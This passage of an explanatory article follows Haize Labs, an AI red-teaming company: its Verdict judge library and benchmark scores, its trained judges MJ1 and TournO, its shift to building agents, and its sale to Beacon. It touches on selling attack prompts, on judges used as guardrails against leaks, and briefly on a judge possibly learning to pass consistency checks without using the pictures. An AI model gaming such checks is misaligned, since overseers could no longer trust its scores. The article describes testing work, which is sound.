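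The company was also still selling attacks. In a testimonial on the same page, Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security company, praised the speed and variety of the attack prompts. Tang's work now extended to financial services and to voice agents that talk to customers, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile. Tests of a voice agent have to account for background noise and what the caller said earlier, as well as deliberate attacks.

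All four parts of the platform depended on good judges, because a failure the judges missed would not show up in monitoring or be fixed. Judges are usually language models themselves, so they can be as brittle as the systems they score.

### Verdict

In February 2025 the company released Verdict, a free software library for building better judges. The paper *Verdict* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) lists the faults of a judge that makes a single call to a language model. It may favour whichever answer comes first, give too much weight to style and tone, or return its score in a format that other software can't read. Developers can train a specialised judge instead, but the paper warns that such judges tend to overfit, doing well on examples like those they were trained on and worse on others. Its sources for this include Sphynx, a tool Haize Labs released in August 2024 for provoking hallucinations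 (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Verdict uses more computing power on each judgement. A developer builds a judge from several steps, each with its own instructions, model and scoring scale. One step might reason about the question, others might argue opposite sides, and another might check an explanation. A final step combines the scores, for example by averaging them or taking the highest.

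Suppose the publisher's chatbot signs its letter of apology "the man with the greenhouse key". Three judges score how much the letter gives away, from 1 to 10, and explain their scores. The scores are 2, 6 and 3, and the explanation for the 2 is that the letter names nobody. A checking step then compares each explanation with the novel, in which only the gardener has a greenhouse key, and the scores become 7, 6 and 5, which average 6. If the publisher blocks every reply that scores 7 or more, it would block the letter using the highest score but not using the average. Using the highest score catches more leaks because one high score is enough to block a reply, but for the same reason it blocks more harmless replies.

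Verdict can also use a model's uncertainty. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 3, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 5, an ordinary judge will most often report 3, but Verdict can report the weighted average, 3.5.

Kalra and Tang tested a different design on each of three benchmarks. On XSTest, which checks whether a judge can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, they used a reasoning step and then averaged two judges' scores. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers, they used four steps of argument for and against the answers before a judge decided. On ExpertQA, where the judge must decide whether answers to specialists' questions are factual, they used three judges with a check on each and took the highest score. The table gives the percentage each judge got right.

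| Benchmark | Verdict | GPT-4o alone | Best o1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 96.44 | 96.00 | 96.00 |
| JudgeBench | 63.55 | 56.57 | 75.43 |
| ExpertQA | 79.17 | 64.67 | 69.91 |

Verdict's lead on XSTest means little, since it got only two more of the 450 prompts right. On JudgeBench, the arguing steps raised GPT-4o's score by seven points, but it still scored far below o1-preview. Kalra and Tang describe this result as second only to the o1 models, but in their table Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scores slightly higher, at 64.29%.

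The impressive result is on ExpertQA, where Verdict beat GPT-4o by 14.5 points while using GPT-4o for every step. A version built on the smaller GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o by three points. However, Kalra and Tang took the rivals' scores from a public leaderboard, so part of the gap may come from different instructions. They also don't report how many designs they tried before choosing these three. A customer with a new task has no benchmark to choose by and might pick a worse design. The results do support the more modest claim that extra steps can make the same model a much better judge on some tasks.

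Kalra and Tang also list uses for a judge beyond testing. It can serve as a guardrail on a live application, pick the best of several answers, or act as a reward model, whose scores are used to train another model. The last use matters most for work such as legal drafting, where no simple check can show whether an answer is right. A company with a good judge for such work has much of what it needs to train a model to do it.

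### Judges and reward models

Haize Labs then began to train its own judges. According to AI Engineer's profile, Tang was exploring evaluators, trained by reinforcement learning, that write their own criteria for each task and explain their assessments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned high rewards more likely. One of the company's small judges for text was j1-micro.

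A later judge, MJ1, compares answers that contain pictures. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) addresses the problem that models attend less to a picture as they write more text about it. A judge that reasons at length before scoring may therefore barely be using the picture by the time it decides. MJ1 has to describe the pictures first. It then lists the claims each answer makes, checks them against its descriptions, applies the criteria for the task and scores both answers from 1 to 10, with no ties. If the task was to paint a front door red and change nothing else, MJ1 might note in its description that one of the edited houses is missing a window.

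During training, each attempt could earn up to 0.2 points for using the right format, 1 point for preferring the answer that people had preferred, and another point for preferring the same answer when the two swapped places. Before the researchers added this last reward, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was right equally often. Afterwards, it chose them almost equally often. The researchers compared each attempt's score with its group's average, so if the average was 1.2, an attempt that earned 2.2 counted as +1 and one that earned 0.2 as −1.

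MJ1 matched people's preferences in 77.0% of the 4,000 comparisons in a benchmark called MMRB2. The open model it was built from scored 58.5%, so the training clearly worked. MJ1's lead over Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 76.3%, is much less certain because a difference of about 30 comparisons could easily be chance. Gemini also did better on two of the four kinds of task. One was conversations that mix text and pictures, where MJ1 improved least and which had no category of their own in the training data. MJ1 uses only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each word it processes, so it should need little enough computing power to run many times during another model's training.

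Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the judging method depends on the pictures. They gave the untrained model the right pictures, pictures from other examples, or a blank grey square. Without the right pictures, its accuracy fell close to chance. Its preferences were least consistent with pictures from other examples, presumably because its accurate description of the wrong scene matched none of the claims. The researchers concede that a trained model could in principle learn to give consistent verdicts without using the pictures, but think this would be difficult.

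TournO, short for "tournament optimization", deals with how to use judgements in training. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps, drafts four replies to a restaurant's angry customer, and a judge scores them 7, 7, 7 and 8. The scores hardly separate the replies, and the 8 may be a fluke. *ArenaRL*, a separate project based on the same idea, describes how individual scores are noisy and can hide real differences when many answers are similarly good. Comparing two replies side by side may reveal that one offers a refund the restaurant doesn't give. If the judge compares every pair, the replies might finish with three, two, one and zero wins, giving a clear ranking to train on.

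But a tournament always has a winner, even among four equally bad replies, so a model trained on tournaments alone might learn to favor replies for trivial differences. Individual scores can prevent this, because when all four replies score the same, training favors none of them. According to AI Engineer's company profile, TournO combines individual scores with comparisons from small tournaments and adjusts the balance between them to reduce overfitting. *Reasoning Arena*, a June 2026 paper whose authors thank their colleagues at the French developer Mistral AI, cites TournO.

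### From tools to agents

By spring 2026, Haize Labs was offering to do customers' work as well as test it. In a job advertisement of 2 April, *Vertical AI Lead* (2026), it described an "agent foundry" that produced agents at least as good as human experts. The person hired would build agents for many industries, produce prototypes within 24 hours, win sales and be responsible for profits in each industry. On its careers page, the company called itself "the AI that builds the AI". WorkOS had profiled it as a safety-testing company in November 2025, so it probably changed how it presented itself that winter.

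AI Engineer's profile, last checked on 28 August 2026, begins by saying that Haize Labs builds agents for enterprises. Testing had become part of a package called the Reliability Harness, which combined agents made for the customer with models that supervise them, simulated tasks, deliberate attacks, guardrails, and tools for experts to mark the agents' work. Staff first audited a customer's data, then built the agent, compared it with human experts on data it hadn't seen, and taught the customer's team how it worked. Testing on unseen data was an improvement on the AI21 project, whose final scores apparently came from the prompts used in training.

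Haize Labs continued to offer testing. When the company was sold, *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) still listed red-teaming, guardrails, evaluation and monitoring as its products. The main change was that by 2026 Haize Labs would also build the application, whereas in 2025 it looked for faults in applications that customers had built.

The company gave its clearest reason for building agents in the April advertisement. It wrote that AI had a "jagged intelligence surface", meaning that models were superhuman at well-defined tests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad but fell short in many real jobs. Haize Labs wanted to close that gap in specialised fields that general models handle badly. This reason does not explain why a testing company in particular should build such agents.

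The research suggests that Haize Labs moved from testing models to building agents partly because it could reuse its testing work. To test an agent for an insurer, the company first had to work out with the insurer's staff what a good decision looks like and build a judge that recognises one. The same judge could then be used to train the agent with reinforcement learning. Money was probably another reason. A customer may pay for a test once before a launch, but an agent that does daily work can bring in fees for as long as it runs. Large AI laboratories can also build much of their own testing software. The company did not give any of these reasons publicly.

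The change also weakened the founders' original argument that models need testers without a conflict of interest, because a company that certifies its own agents as reliable has such a conflict. Comparing the agents with human experts reduces this problem, particularly if the customer chooses the experts and keeps the test data.

### Free help for small businesses

Alongside its paid work, Haize Labs ran a free programme called FreeAINYC, in which its staff worked inside small New York businesses, according to DevCuration's account, which draws on a Fast Company report. The company's small-business customers included family restaurants and immigration law firms, according to Josh Scott's BetaKit report on the sale.

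These businesses rarely have anyone who could evaluate an AI system, so they are a hard test of whether an agent can run without expert supervision. Mistakes can also be serious, since an immigration client who misses a filing deadline may lose the right to stay in the country.

Fast Company also reported that Tang had worked with TrueBallot, which runs union elections, on moving its systems to the cloud, signing up customers and counting ballots. Beacon owned TrueBallot, so it had a chance to see Tang's work before it bought Haize Labs. It is unclear whether this work was part of the free programme.

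### The sale to Beacon

Beacon announced its purchase of Haize Labs on 17 September 2026. Beacon buys small, profitable software companies in unfashionable fields, adds AI to their products and says it intends to keep them for the long term. Scott (2026) reported in *AI rollup company Beacon closes $225-million Series C round* that it had bought more than 30 businesses by June. By the time of the Haize Labs deal it owned 45, which together served more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, "from campgrounds to construction companies".

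Beacon (2026) said in the German version of its announcement that Haize Labs' leaders would run its new applied AI research group. The whole team joined it. Tang became vice president of AI research, in charge of the AI system that Beacon installs across its companies. DevCuration found no public job title for Li or anyone else on the team. Beacon's chief executive, Nilam Ganenthiran, wrote that the hard part was making AI reliable enough for customers to depend on every day, and added, "That is exactly what Haize does." Tang said that large corporations would have plenty of AI anyway, and that the harder problem was making it useful to the businesses where most people work.

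Beacon wants the group to build testing tools that all its companies can share, but DevCuration points out that the companies need different definitions of failure. An agent that offers a camper the wrong pitch has made a small mistake, while one that sends a union member the wrong ballot may have spoiled an election. A judge that gave both the same accuracy score would miss this difference. The group therefore plans to turn each company's expertise into a separate standard of good work. This is slow because somebody has to question the people who know the rules and exceptions, but Haize Labs had been doing it for its own customers.

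Neither side disclosed the price or whether Beacon paid in cash or shares, so outsiders can't tell whether Haize Labs sold for more or less than the $100 million valuation reported in 2024. General Catalyst, which co-led Beacon's June round with HarbourVest Partners, was probably also Haize Labs' main backer. It may have helped bring the two companies together, but that is a guess.

DevCuration's description of the company's team page at the time of the sale names Tang and Li as co-founders and does not mention Liu. This suggests that Liu had already left, but when and why are unclear.

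The job site Simplify notes that Beacon disclosed no plan for Haize Labs' customers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and the others may have had to find another tester. Beacon could keep selling the tests, but it bought the team to work on its own companies, and testing AI labs' models would take engineers away from that work.

Other independent testers had also been sold. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, another startup that tested AI applications, and the legal AI company Harvey bought Guardrails AI. The buyers get tools they need for their own products, but their competitors may not want to show unreleased models to a tester owned by a rival. This is less of a problem for Beacon than for OpenAI, because Beacon doesn't compete with the laboratories.

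Beacon has kept growing since the sale. In October it bought Ganaz, a Seattle company that makes payroll and personnel software for farms, according to Stiffler's *Seattle farmworker payroll startup Ganaz acquired as CEO Hannah Freeman steps away* (2026). In November the Canada Pension Plan's investment board bought a $50 million stake, helping bring the June round to $425 million, according to BetaKit's *CPPIB takes $50-million USD stake in AI holding firm Beacon Software* (2026). Payroll is a good example of what the research group now has to get right, because an agent that calculates 99% of wages correctly would still pay one worker in a hundred the wrong amount every payday.
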